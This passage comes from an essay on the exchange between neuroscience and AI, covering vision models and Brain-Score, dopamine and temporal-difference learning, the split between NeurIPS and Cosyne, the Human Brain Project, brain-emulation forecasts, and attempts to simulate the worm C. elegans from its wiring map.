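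AlexNet's other main ingredients came from outside biology. Backpropagation set its weights. Its 1.2 million training photographs came from the web, and paid online workers had labelled them. Training took five to six days on two graphics processors, chips made for video games that are also good at doing many multiplications at once. LeCun had been using repeated local detectors for more than two decades, so data and hardware probably explain more of the jump in 2012 than biology does. AlexNet's first layer did learn to detect edges at various angles, rather like Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells, although nobody had programmed it to do so.

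The neuroscientist Anthony Zador uses this history in *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* (The Transmitter, April 2026) to argue that understanding can transfer from one field to another in a way that prediction alone cannot. The example supports him, but the understanding that transferred was modest. Hubel and Wiesel had an idea of how an early stage of vision might be wired, but they didn't know how a brain recognises a dog. Engineers built a network that could recognise dogs without learning how brains do it.

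### Predicting neurons with a trained network

Neuroscientists then began to use these networks as models of the brain. Primates recognise objects with a chain of areas called the ventral stream, which runs from V1, where the edge detectors are, through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex, or IT. Neurons in IT respond to complicated things such as faces, and it is hard to predict what any one of them will respond to.

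In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and their colleagues at MIT reported that a network trained only to recognise objects could predict much of the activity in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex (IT). They showed the same images to monkeys and to the network. For each recording site in the monkeys' brains, they fitted a weighted sum of the network's units to the site's responses to some of the images, then tested it on the rest. The network's top layer explained about half of the variation in IT responses that was not due to noise in the recordings. Across the models they tried, those that were better at recognising objects tended to predict IT better.

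The result was surprising partly because models designed to resemble the cortex did worse. One was HMAX, which *Neural Tuning Size in a Model of Primate Visual Processing* describes as a stack of layers running from V1-like edge detectors to units that recognise parts of an image at any position and scale. Following the anatomy mattered less than performing the task well. This suggests a "why" explanation, which Marr put at his top level, that IT responds as it does because recognising objects requires something like those responses.

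Later studies found that the order of the layers roughly matches the order of the brain areas. *STSBench* summarises these studies as showing that early layers best predict V1 and later layers best predict V4 and IT. In one network described in *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved*, the layer that best predicted V4 came before the one that best predicted IT. After correction for noise, the predictions correlated with the recorded responses at 0.95 for V4 and 0.88 for IT.

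The brain may build up its picture of an object in the same order as the network, but a good match between layers and brain areas does not prove it. St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) tested this inference in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations* by training networks directly on brain scans of people's V1 to V4, without any recognition task. One network predicted all four areas jointly, and another had a separate branch for each area. Only the first learned a hierarchy, but the second still predicted the areas accurately.

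### Brain-Score and its critics

Brain-Score, which Martin Schrimpf, DiCarlo and others launched in 2018, turned such comparisons into a public ranking. It rates networks on how well they predict neural responses in the areas of the ventral stream and how closely their behaviour matches that of people and monkeys. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) describes the calculation for one of the IT tests, which uses responses from 168 recording sites in macaques to 3,200 images. The test divides the correlation between predicted and actual responses at the median site by 0.82, the correlation between two halves of the recordings. A raw correlation of 0.41 would therefore give a score of 0.5.

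Bowers and colleagues objected that this sort of test doesn't show why a network predicts well. The researchers in the IT experiment deliberately varied the size, position and orientation of the objects, but Brain-Score averages over all of these. Another of its tests comes from experiments that compared photographs with line drawings to find out how much people and networks rely on shape, and the averaging loses that comparison too. Since objects in a category tend to share colours and textures as well as shapes, a network could predict a neuron's response to a face from skin texture while the neuron was responding to the shape.

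Earlier evidence suggested that networks and people use different features to recognise objects. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the outline of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People nearly always identified the pictures by outline, while standard networks trained on ImageNet mostly used texture. Bowers and colleagues reviewed many other findings from the psychology of vision and concluded that networks account for almost none of them. They wanted modellers to explain the results of controlled experiments, in which researchers change one thing at a time, before competing on prediction.

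Geirhos was less pessimistic. In *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023) replied that networks change quickly, so today's failures are a poor guide to tomorrow's, and that a good model should both predict and explain. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) thought the networks' great capacity was an advantage, because one general model could cover many mental abilities as well as individual effects. But Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, reported that the mismatch with human strategies was getting worse as networks became larger and more accurate. This is evidence against the hope that engineering progress alone will fix the problem, and it weakens the link Yamins had found between a network's skill and its resemblance to the brain. In their response, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models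 of human vision* (2023), Bowers and his coauthors agreed that networks would be important in modelling vision but still disputed how to judge the resemblance.

In the 2026 study of how Brain-Score is calculated, researchers changed a network's weights without changing what the network did. This moved its IT score by as much as switching to a different architecture would, but left its V1, V2 and V4 scores almost unchanged. Since two networks that do the same thing can get quite different scores, it is risky to read small differences in the rankings as differences in how brain-like a design is.

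### Foundation models of the mouse cortex

Other researchers now train networks on brain recordings instead of object recognition. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice watching videos. Their network predicts each neuron's activity over time from the video, the direction of the mouse's gaze, the width of its pupils and whether it is running. On recordings from an earlier study, the network was 25–46% more accurate than the previous best model.

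The team trained the core of the network on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice, froze it, and fitted only the surrounding parts to new animals. They measured accuracy as a correlation, adjusted for neural noise so that a perfect model would score 1. Models with the shared core passed 0.65 with less than 30 minutes of data from each new mouse, while models trained from scratch needed more than an hour. The network was trained only on natural videos, but it also predicted responses to drifting stripes and moving dots. Although the core was trained on neural activity, models using it also helped to predict anatomical cell types and which neurons connect to which.

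A larger project, *OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026), suggests that this approach needs many more recordings. It used data from over 2.3 million neurons in 73 mice. Accuracy kept rising as the team added data, but enlarging the network beyond 80 million adjustable numbers hardly improved its neural predictions. When the network was given the video and the activity of 256 other neurons, its predictions correlated with single responses at 0.37. This figure includes the neurons' own noise, so it can't be compared directly with Wang's. Willeke and colleagues acknowledged that networks of this type are hard to interpret, which limits what biologists can learn from them.

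Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) have begun probing one such network as a physiologist would probe an animal, by showing it simple patterns and recording from its units. In *How ‘Neural’ is a Neural Foundation Model?*, they found that its successive stages represent the patterns in qualitatively different ways. According to The Brief's *What computer brains actually learn about vision?* (2026), a summary of *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026), even networks with equal prediction scores differed dramatically in how they encoded angle, contrast and motion, and only some of them matched the mouse.

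### Prediction against explanation

*Trading places*, a March 2026 essay in The Transmitter by the Harvard psychologist Samuel Gershman, uses the Parkinson's drug L-DOPA to illustrate the difference between prediction and explanation. L-DOPA eases symptoms by raising levels of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, but it can also cause headaches. A program might therefore use a patient's headaches to predict how well the drug is working, but a headache pill would not change the Parkinson's symptoms. In Gershman's view, causal explanations rest on the predictions that still hold after interventions like this one. Finding such predictions involves measuring and manipulating a system's parts, which neither Brain-Score nor a foundation model does by itself.

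Zador's essay describes a network that Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained on tens of millions of simulated orbits. It became very good at predicting where planets would go next, but when they trained it further to work out the force of gravity, the law it implied was nonsense and varied with the sample of data they examined. Something similar can happen with neurons. Nautilus reports that in 2020 Tatiana Engel and Mikhail Genkin tested flexible models on artificial data from a system whose workings they knew, and some of the models that predicted best were the least like the real system.

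In *Prediction Versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta asks what science loses when opaque programs replace traditional models. Crook and Kästner reply in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman* that there is no fundamental trade-off between prediction and understanding, even though networks are hard to understand. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* says the success of these models makes sense given recent findings that animals of the same species share large-scale patterns of brain activity, which a network can learn from many individuals.

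A predictive network is useful as something to experiment on. In 2019 Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and DiCarlo used one to design images meant to make chosen V4 neurons fire more than any natural photograph did. When they showed these images to monkeys, many of the neurons fired as predicted. *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex* (Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar, 2026) extended the approach to changes in IT after monkeys learn new objects. These are much better tests than a league table, because they change what the animal sees or learns and check whether the prediction holds. But they don't change the parts of its visual system, so a network could pass them even if it works quite differently inside.

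The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are investing tens of millions of dollars in foundation models of the brain. Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink each released or started building one in 2026. In November 2026, Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether such models would explain the brain or only predict it, and whether an explanation would have to include the body.

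### Temporal-difference learning

The exchange over reward began in psychology. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that animals learn about a signal only to the extent that what follows surprises them. Richard Sutton, who had studied psychology, and Andrew Barto developed this idea into a method for computer programs, called temporal-difference learning. A program keeps an estimate, V, of how much reward it can expect from each situation. As it moves from one situation to the next, it calculates an error:

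δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward the program has just received, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The program then adds a fraction of the error to V(now).

Suppose an animal sees a light and then gets a drop of juice worth 1, with γ set to 0.9. The light comes at random times, so the moment before it always has a value of about zero. At first the light's value is also zero, so its appearance gives an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, and the juice gives an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. If the animal adds a tenth of the juice error to the light's value on each trial, that value rises to 0.1 after one trial, 0.19 after two and about 0.9 after 22, and eventually reaches 1. The light then gives an error of 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and the juice, now fully expected, gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice fails to arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

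| Error at | Before learning | After learning | After learning, no juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The light | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The usual time of the juice | 1 | 0 | −1 |

When there are several steps between the light and the juice, value spreads back through them one at a time, because the estimate at each step is adjusted toward the estimate at the next. So a program can learn from changes in its own estimates before a game ends. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM used this method to train a network that played backgammon almost as well as the best human players.

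### Dopamine as a prediction error

Wolfram Schultz, a neurophysiologist, had meanwhile been recording dopamine neurons in monkeys that received juice. In 1997 he, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that the recordings closely resembled the errors in the table. Before learning, the neurons fired a burst when the juice arrived. After learning, they fired a burst at the signal, and their firing did not change when the juice arrived. If the juice failed to come, their firing dipped at the moment the juice was due.

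The dip in firing stands for a negative error, but dopamine neurons fire only a few times a second at rest, so their rate can't fall far.

Researchers have since tested the theory by intervening in the brain. When an animal already knows that a tone predicts sugar, it normally learns little about a light that comes on with the tone, because the sugar is no surprise. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg, Patricia Janak and colleagues used light to activate rats' dopamine neurons when the expected sugar arrived, creating an artificial prediction error. The rats then learned to associate the second signal with sugar. This experiment is closer to Gershman's standard for an explanation than anything in Brain-Score, because the experimenters manipulated the signal that, according to the theory, drives learning.

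The theory and backpropagation address different parts of credit assignment. The theory explains how an animal can work out which earlier moment deserves credit for a reward, but not which of the billions of synapses active at that moment should change.

### Optimistic and pessimistic neurons

In the standard theory, all dopamine neurons should signal the same thing about whether a reward is better or worse than expected. In 2017 researchers at DeepMind found that programs played Atari games better if they learned the whole range of rewards that might follow, instead of just the average. Will Dabney, a member of that team, then looked for the same kind of learning in the brain with colleagues including Naoshige Uchida at Harvard. They published the result in 2020.

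The method needs only a small change to the rule. Some units respond more strongly to good surprises, and others to bad ones. If a cue is followed by either one or nine drops of juice, with equal odds, a unit that weights both kinds of surprise equally settles on an estimate of 5, the average. A unit that gives good surprises three times the weight settles on 7, because 3 × (9 − 7) equals 7 − 1. A unit with the opposite bias settles on 3. If five drops then arrive, the unit with an estimate of 3 signals a good surprise, the unit with an estimate of 7 signals a bad one, and the unit with an estimate of 5 signals nothing.

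Dabney and colleagues found this kind of disagreement in dopamine neurons recorded from mice that received rewards of varying size. The neurons switched from dips to bursts of firing at different reward sizes, and those that switched at larger sizes tended to amplify good surprises more. The team could recover the rough shape of the reward distribution from the neurons' responses. The result doesn't show that mice use this information, and the neurons might differ for other reasons. But engineers had given neuroscientists a specific pattern to look for that the older theory would not have led them to expect.

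### The challenge from timing

The prediction-error account now has a serious rival. Vijay Namboodiri's group in San Francisco argues that an animal learns mainly by looking back when a reward arrives and working out whether a signal has come before rewards more often than chance would predict. In their model, ANCCR, dopamine conveys how strongly an event is associated with reward as a possible cause. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* explains that the memory used for looking back fades at a rate set by the usual interval between rewards.

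Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, tested how the time between rewards affects learning. Thirsty mice heard a quarter-second tone and then got sugar water. Some waited a minute between trials and had 50 a day, while others waited ten minutes and had six a day. Mice in the ten-minute group began licking in anticipation after 8.8 trials on average, and those in the one-minute group after 94. The dopamine response to the tone appeared after 3.6 and 36 trials, respectively. Both groups needed about the same total time to learn, so fitting ten times as many trials into that time did not speed up learning. The researchers found a similar pattern when the tone predicted a shock.

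Temporal-difference learning doesn't rule this out, because the fraction of the error that the animal adds can be set to anything. A modeller could match the data by making it ten times larger for the mice with widely spaced trials, but the theory gives no reason to do so, whereas the look-back model predicts the difference. Namboodiri's group makes a related point in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, about why dopamine sometimes climbs steadily as a reward gets closer. In their experiment, the gap between trials determined whether it climbed. Prediction-error models can reproduce this by adjusting γ, but one version has to adjust it in the opposite direction from a rival account in which dopamine tracks value, and no principle determines which is right.

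There is also evidence for prediction errors. Lechen Qian, Uchida and colleagues gave mice extra rewards after they had learned that an odour predicted one. Responses to the original odour weakened more when the extra rewards came without warning than when another odour announced them. A prediction-error model can explain this because unannounced rewards raise the value of waiting, so the original odour no longer signals much improvement. A model that looks back should predict more similar effects in the two cases, since the original odour comes before a smaller share of rewards in both. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* proposes that mice may group the two odours together, so that a reward after either one helps preserve the link. That could be true, but it is an extra assumption, much like the adjustable learning rate in prediction-error models.

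Both camps accept the bursts and dips that Schultz recorded but disagree about the calculation behind them. The timing results are currently the harder ones for the older theory to explain.

### What each field gained

Engineers mainly took a wiring plan from the study of vision. It told them where to put connections but not how strong to make them. In return, neuroscientists got a good way to predict neurons' responses and a plausible reason why IT is organised as it is. They did not learn the procedure IT uses, Marr's middle level, because nobody could state the network's procedure either. In the study of reward, the two fields shared the procedure itself, as an equation short enough to work through by hand. Researchers could therefore say exactly where it should fail, and Burke and colleagues could design an experiment to test that.

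In 2015 DeepMind combined the two ideas in a program that learned to play 49 Atari games from the pixels on the screen. It had layers of repeated local detectors, and it learned by backpropagating temporal-difference errors. On many of the games it did about as well as a professional game tester, although its designers could not say how it chose its moves.

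## How one research community became two

DeepMind's Atari program drew on both brain science and machine learning at a time when researchers in the two fields had largely stopped meeting. In the 1980s they had gone to the same conferences and often worked on the same questions. By 2015 they had separate conferences, and different funders paid them for different kinds of results.

### A conference for brains and machines

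The leading AI conference, NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), began as a meeting about both brains and machines. In 1982 Yaser Abu-Mostafa of the California Institute of Technology organised a workshop on John Hopfield's new model of a neural network, and 75 people came. The first full conference followed in Denver in November 1987. According to Fesenmaier's *How Caltech Launched a Leading AI Conference*, about 600 scientists attended, including biologists, engineers and mathematicians. Carver Mead gave the first plenary talk, on engineering networks that process sensory signals. Terrence Sejnowski, who had worked with Hinton on the Boltzmann machine, gave the second, on biological applications.

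In The Transmitter's *The origins of COSYNE*, Anthony Zador recalls that experimenters in the late 1980s kept asking computational neuroscientists what use theory was in neuroscience. NeurIPS was one of the few meetings where computational neuroscientists felt welcome. By the mid-1990s, he writes, the meeting had moved to pure machine learning, and neuroscience was increasingly an afterthought.

*Topic Space Trajectories* (2020), an analysis of machine-learning papers from 1987 to 2018, supports his memory. The three topics with the largest shares at the start all declined later: planning and reasoning, neural networks, and a topic that combined neurons with dynamic neural networks. The analysis covers many conferences and journals, some of which did not exist in 1987, so it doesn't show the share of neuroscience at NeurIPS alone. But it suggests that researchers were losing interest in artificial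 networks as well as real neurons. Many had turned to statistical methods such as support vector machines, which sort examples by finding the widest gap between categories. Nobody thought a brain worked that way, but for years these methods performed as well as networks or better. Networks came back after 2012 because they won competitions.

Zador responded in 1996 with a small, invitation-only workshop at the Jackson Hole ski resort. He wanted to get theorists and experimenters talking, and gave experimenters more of the talks because he suspected that theorists would tolerate unfamiliar jargon more readily than experimenters would tolerate equations. The workshop grew into an open conference, Computational and Systems Neuroscience, or Cosyne, which Zador founded in 2004 with Alexandre Pouget, Carlos Brody and Mike Shadlen. About 200 people came to the first conference. Its stated purpose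 is to understand "how neural systems function". Cosyne brought theorists and experimenters within neuroscience together while neuroscience and AI were moving further apart.

Cosyne 2026, held in Lisbon in March, had 1,366 attendees, almost the same number as NeurIPS had in 2010 (1,354). In 2025 NeurIPS had about 26,400 registrants and accepted 5,290 of 21,575 papers, according to the NeurIPS (2025) fact sheet. The gap between the two conferences reflects the growth of NeurIPS more than the size of neuroscience. Cosyne's organisers limit attendance so that everyone can sit in the same room, and the Society for Neuroscience, which covers the whole field, draws more than 20,000 people to its annual meeting.

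The two communities still overlap somewhat. One of the six invited speakers at NeurIPS in 2025, Andrew Saxe, is a theoretical neuroscientist. The conference also gave its Sejnowski–Hinton Prize, which Hinton funded with Nobel money, to the 2016 paper on random feedback weights. Zador reports that artificial networks have returned as a major influence at Cosyne after a long absence.

### Citations and careers

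Conferences are only a rough guide to who works with whom. Fontaine, Gargiulo and colleagues (2023), in *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience*, looked at about 856,000 papers published in 421 neuroscience journals between 1970 and 2019. They counted a paper as AI-related if its title or abstract contained a listed AI keyword. Only 3% of the papers qualified, though the share had risen to about 10% by the end of the period. Twenty-three of the journals published a third of the AI papers.

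They then traced the authors' careers. Among authors who had never published an AI paper, 77% had worked in neuroscience, clinical neurology or brain imaging. So had 78% of those who published a little AI, but only 45% and 42% of the two groups that published the most AI. Authors in these two groups had typically started in computer science or engineering, and many continued to publish mainly in those fields.

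Researchers who worked on AI and those who didn't wrote papers together less often than chance would predict. This gap grew until 2015, when it began to narrow. Citations were less divided, as researchers throughout neuroscience cited the AI papers even though those papers increasingly drew on computer science and mathematics. Fontaine and colleagues describe this as a social separation without a strict divide in knowledge.

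Their evidence covers only AI within neuroscience, so it can't show how often machine-learning researchers cite work on brains. It also leaves out conference proceedings, where computer scientists publish much of their best work.

*A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience* (Fontaine, 2025), a follow-up study, mapped the same literature by subject and found that AI and neuroscience were still growing together, mainly in research on neurodegenerative diseases. But AI methods developed in one part of neuroscience rarely spread to the others. A program that finds early signs of Alzheimer's disease in a brain scan counts as AI in neuroscience, but nobody needs a theory of how brains or networks compute to write or use it. Neuroscientists can therefore use more AI every year while the shared inquiry of 1987 stays small.

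Some people did move between the two fields, with large consequences. Demis Hassabis earned a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience and met Shane Legg at a computational neuroscience unit in London. In 2010 they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. The company hired many neuroscientists, but it became famous for what its programs could do.

### The Human Brain Project

While engineers were training networks on photographs, Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, was trying to build a brain from its parts. He had started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 to simulate a piece of rat cortex on an IBM supercomputer. In a 2009 TED talk, he said that it was possible to build a human brain within ten years, and that if he succeeded he would send a hologram to talk to the audience.

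He was confident because his laboratory had spent years measuring how individual rat neurons fire and connect, and equations for a single neuron already worked well. The cortex also seems to repeat a similar local arrangement of cells across its surface. He argued that if one patch could be modelled accurately, a bigger computer could run many patches, and intelligent behaviour should follow without anyone programming it.

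In January 2013 the European Commission chose Henry Markram's Human Brain Project as one of two scientific "flagships", each due to receive up to €1 billion over ten years. The project ran from October 2013 to September 2023 and cost about €607 million, of which the European Union paid €406 million.

In 2014 the project's leaders dropped cognitive neuroscience, the study of how brains produce abilities such as memory and language, from its core plans. That July more than 150 neuroscientists sent the Commission an open letter threatening to boycott the project, which they considered too narrow and badly governed. The letter later reached about 800 signatures. Pouget, Cosyne's co-founder, was one of the organisers. Peter Dayan, who had helped to link dopamine with prediction errors, called the goal of a large-scale simulation of the human brain "radically premature".

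Critics objected on scientific grounds that too much was unknown. A modeller who doesn't know the strengths of most synapses has to fill them in by rule, and an elaborate simulation with the wrong values may be no closer to a brain than a simple one. Modellers would also have no good way to tell whether it was closer without a theory of what the circuit was supposed to compute. A mediation committee largely sided with the critics in 2015. Markram lost control of the project, and its new leaders turned it towards shared tools and data.

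The same year, Blue Brain published its best-known result, a simulation of about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses in a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, nearly three million times as many. The Human Brain Project produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, a computing platform called EBRAINS, two kinds of computer with brain-inspired hardware, and personalised models that surgeons have tested for locating the source of epileptic seizures. These are respectable results that researchers still use, but none of them is a simulation of a human brain.

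In 2013, machine learning networks could label photographs. By the time the Human Brain Project closed, they had beaten the best Go players, predicted the shapes of most known proteins and, with ChatGPT, begun to hold conversations with the public. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that training GPT-4, the company's best model at the time, had cost more than $100 million. That was well below the cost of Markram's project.

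Most of the scientists in the Human Brain Project wanted to understand or treat brains, which the engineers had not attempted, so it would be unfair to call this a race. But Markram had promised a machine that would talk to people, and those who built one had ignored nearly all the biology he thought it needed.

### Forecasts that the brain would come first

Like Markram, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom looked to the brain for guidance. In 2008, while both were at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, they published *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*. A brain emulation is a computer copy of a nervous system that reproduces its causal workings closely enough to behave as the original would. Their plan was to preserve a brain, slice and scan it, use software to reconstruct its cells and connections from the images, and run the resulting model.

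Brain emulation appealed to Sandberg and Bostrom because each step extended existing technology, so people could measure progress. In AI, they thought, nobody could tell how far away success was. They also thought emulation could work without a theory of the mind. A programmer can copy software onto a new computer without understanding it, as long as the computer carries out the basic instructions correctly. Similarly, a good enough account of neurons and synapses might be sufficient to copy a brain.

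The computing power required depends heavily on how much detail is "good enough". The roadmap estimated that a model of spiking neurons would need about 10¹⁸ calculations per second, and that a computer this fast would cost $1 million by 2019. A model with the detailed electrical behaviour of each cell would need 10²², available at that price in 2033, and one that included the cell's chemistry would need 10²⁵, available in 2044. These dates, which were for the hardware alone, proved somewhat optimistic. Frontier, the first public supercomputer to reach 10¹⁸ on the standard test, did so in 2022 and cost around $600 million. A bigger obstacle has been that nobody has imaged a whole human brain at anything like the required resolution.

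By 2014, Bostrom had lowered his expectations for whole brain emulation. In *Superintelligence* he read the roadmap as suggesting that the technology might be ready around the middle of the century. He ruled out success within the next 15 years or so because several of the necessary tools did not yet exist. He could not rule out AI in that period, since it might need only the right program.

The economist Robin Hanson made the boldest case for emulation in *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes a future economy run by copied minds. He expected such minds within about a century and thought they would probably arrive before other machines of human ability. He based this ordering on a rough survey of experienced AI researchers, who typically said their own specialities had come 5–10% of the way to human level in the past 20 years, with no sign of acceleration. At that rate, reaching human level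 would take 200 to 400 years.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that progress would continue at the same pace and that researchers could judge how far they still had to go. Both assumptions were wrong. AlexNet was already four years old when Hanson's book came out, and within ten years one kind of network was doing work that his experts had divided among many specialities. Emulation is still far from reproducing a human brain, and the most ambitious recent attempt, in 2026, simulated a fly.

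Jeff Hawkins, who invented the PalmPilot handheld computer, argued in *On Intelligence* (2004), written with Sandra Blakeslee, that AI had failed because its researchers ignored the brain. He argued that engineers would have to work out how the cortex operates before they could build intelligent machines. The cortex looks much the same whether it handles sight, sound or touch, so Hawkins inferred that it uses one basic method everywhere. He believed it stores patterns and uses them to predict what will come next. In 2005 he co-founded the company Numenta to find this method and turn it into software.

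Hawkins was right to put prediction at the centre of his theory, since language models learn by predicting text, but their designers didn't need a theory of the cortex to train them. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he changed the details of his theory but kept its main claim. He wrote that deep learning still lacked real intelligence because it did not learn continuously, by moving through the world and building models of the objects in it. That may be a real limit on today's methods, but it is a narrower claim than he made in 2004, when he expected machines to need a theory of the cortex for language and mathematics as well.

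Sandberg, Bostrom and Hanson, unlike Hawkins, rightly thought that people could build a mind without understanding it. They expected builders to start from a scanned brain, but so far builders have started from a huge collection of text.

### Money

AI companies now spend far more than governments spend on brain mapping. The BRAIN Initiative, which the US government launched in 2013 to find better ways to record and map neural activity, received $680 million through the National Institutes of Health in the 2023 fiscal year. Congress cut this to $402 million in 2024 and $321 million in 2025. Meta's capital spending in 2025, much of it on data centres for AI, was about $72 billion, more than 200 times the initiative's funding that year. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent about $91 billion.

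This comparison exaggerates the difference. Data centres also serve advertisements and videos, and the BRAIN Initiative is a small part of American neuroscience, on which the National Institutes of Health spend roughly $10 billion a year. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, about half of what the institutes spend on neuroscience. Much of that neuroscience is about disease and was never meant to explain how brains think.

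Money also doesn't explain why machine learning first pulled ahead. AlexNet ran on two graphics processors, and the Human Brain Project won its funding only months later. Most of the big investment in AI came after networks started to work, because a company can sell a system that recognises speech or writes code whether or not anyone can explain it. A better account of the visual cortex has no comparable market. Investment then widened the gap by paying for larger networks and for salaries that universities could not match.

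### Why scores move faster than explanations

The two fields also judge progress differently. A machine learning researcher can train a new network on a public dataset and test it on examples it has never seen. The result is a single number that everyone accepts. AlexNet beat the runner-up so clearly that it persuaded much of the field to change methods without having to agree on why it worked.

The statistician David Donoho, in *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), credited much of machine learning's progress to this arrangement, known as the common task framework. It needs shared data, competing teams and a referee who scores their entries on hidden examples. A failed attempt wastes little effort and everyone can see it, while a small gain by one team gives the others a better starting point. A student can contribute without knowing much theory, and a company can see at once which ideas are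 worth scaling up.

Neuroscience rarely has an agreed way to judge between explanations. The MIT team that studied teaching signals in mouse dendrites, for example, waited more than three years after submitting its paper to see it in print, as ccli notes. At Cosyne 2026, Alex Williams of New York University gave a tutorial, four hours long as recorded, on how to compare two sets of neural signals. He said that no method is best for every case and that the choice depends on the data and the question.

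Some of this slowness comes from working with animals, but biology can move quickly when researchers have a shared way to score their results. Since 1994, teams in a regular competition called CASP have predicted the shapes of proteins that laboratories have measured but not yet published. DeepMind's AlphaFold won so decisively in 2020 that many biologists considered the main prediction problem solved. The step-by-step process by which a chain of amino acids folds into its shape remained a separate question, which CASP did not score.

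Getting a high score is also easier than reaching the goal the score stands for. ImageNet networks, for instance, relied more on texture than on shape, and this didn't hurt their rankings. An explanation has to hold in cases the test left out, so checking it takes longer, and its author may wait years to learn whether it was right. Researchers choosing a first project or a job can see that work judged by scores brings quicker rewards.

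### A keynote in Lisbon

Chris Olah, one of the people who had gone into AI, asked neuroscientists for help in the opening keynote at Cosyne 2026, which he gave by video link. Olah co-founded Anthropic and helped pioneer research into what happens inside artificial networks. He asked the organisers not to post the talk online, so the fullest public account comes from ccli, an audience member who worked partly from notes taken in the dark.

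According to ccli, Olah said at the start that AI had made the world's position too precarious for an ordinary lecture. His worries included AI-designed weapons, authoritarian governments, and the possibility that AI systems deserve moral consideration. He told the audience they had "two to three years" to make a difference. After describing research on language models, he repeatedly appealed for neuroscientists to help his field understand what it was making, arguing in part that these models are easier to study than brains.

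ccli didn't think the talk went over well. The audience applauded an openly hostile question, and people posted jokes about the talk in the conference chat that another attendee later said were in poor taste. A few rows in front of ccli, someone was showing a neighbour a picture of a cat. One person's impression can't establish what 1,366 people thought, and some neuroscientists are clearly interested in the work Olah described. The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* argues that a trained model is more like a mouse or a fruit fly than a traditional scientific model, because neuroscientists did not design its mechanisms and have to discover them.

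ccli's account is useful because they agreed with Olah's technical arguments and still weren't persuaded. They write that a decade earlier it was hard to tell whether a neuroscientist wanted to study intelligence in general or brains in particular, because the field suited both interests. Since then, those interested in general intelligence have tended to leave for AI, which has far more money, while those who care about animals and brains have stayed, and it was this second group that Olah was addressing. ccli was "probably still more interested in worm intelligence than the superhuman variety".

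## The worm, the fly and the microprocessor, where the wiring is known

The worm *C. elegans* is a good test of what a wiring map can explain, because biologists have had a map of its 302 neurons and their connections since 1986. A wiring map, or connectome, of a fruit fly's brain followed in 2024, and enthusiasts have mapped an old computer chip transistor by transistor. Researchers have tried to use each map to explain how the system works. How the chip works was already known, so they could check how close their explanation came.

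### The worm's missing numbers

John White and his colleagues made the worm's map by cutting worms into thin slices and tracing each neuron through electron microscope images, combining the results from five animals. An electron microscope shows where one neuron meets another, but it works only on dead tissue. It can't show how strongly the first neuron affects the second, and often it can't show whether the first excites or inhibits the second. For decades, biologists could measure these effects only by placing a tiny electrode on each neuron, and they could record from about three neurons at once.

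Anyone who simulates the map on a computer has to find the missing numbers some other way. In 2004 a team at Hiroshima University simulated the circuits that control the worm's movement. Their virtual worm reacted to a poke on the head as a real one would, but only because the team had used machine learning to find numbers that produced this reaction. A 2025 article in Asterisk, by a researcher who is building a worm simulation, describes this as a recurring weakness of such models, since numbers that give the right behaviour may be quite unlike those in the animal.

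The best-known attempt, OpenWorm, began on 1 January 2010, when the engineer Giovanni Idili tweeted a new year's resolution to simulate the worm's whole brain. Stephen Larson, a graduate student in neuroscience, saw the tweet, and by early 2011 the two had a team to build a complete, realistic and open-source model of the worm. OpenWorm still exists and has published a series of papers and updates to its model, but according to Asterisk it has made no substantial progress in ten years towards a scientific simulation of the whole brain, because the data weren't available. David Dalrymple, who was working on a similar project at MIT, wrote in 2011 that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem was still open in 2020, but he abandoned his project in 2012.

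### The signal atlas

Researchers at Princeton University have since measured much of what the map leaves out. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) genetically altered worms so that a pulse of light could switch on a single neuron and active neurons would glow. They held each worm still under a microscope, switched on a neuron for up to half a second, watched how the others responded, and moved on to another neuron 30 seconds later. They tested 113 worms and collected data on 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head.

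Only 6% of these pairs passed a strict test for a reliable response. Directly connected pairs were more likely to pass than other pairs, as expected from the map. But many directly connected pairs reliably showed no response, and some neurons responded strongly to others that had almost no wired route to them.

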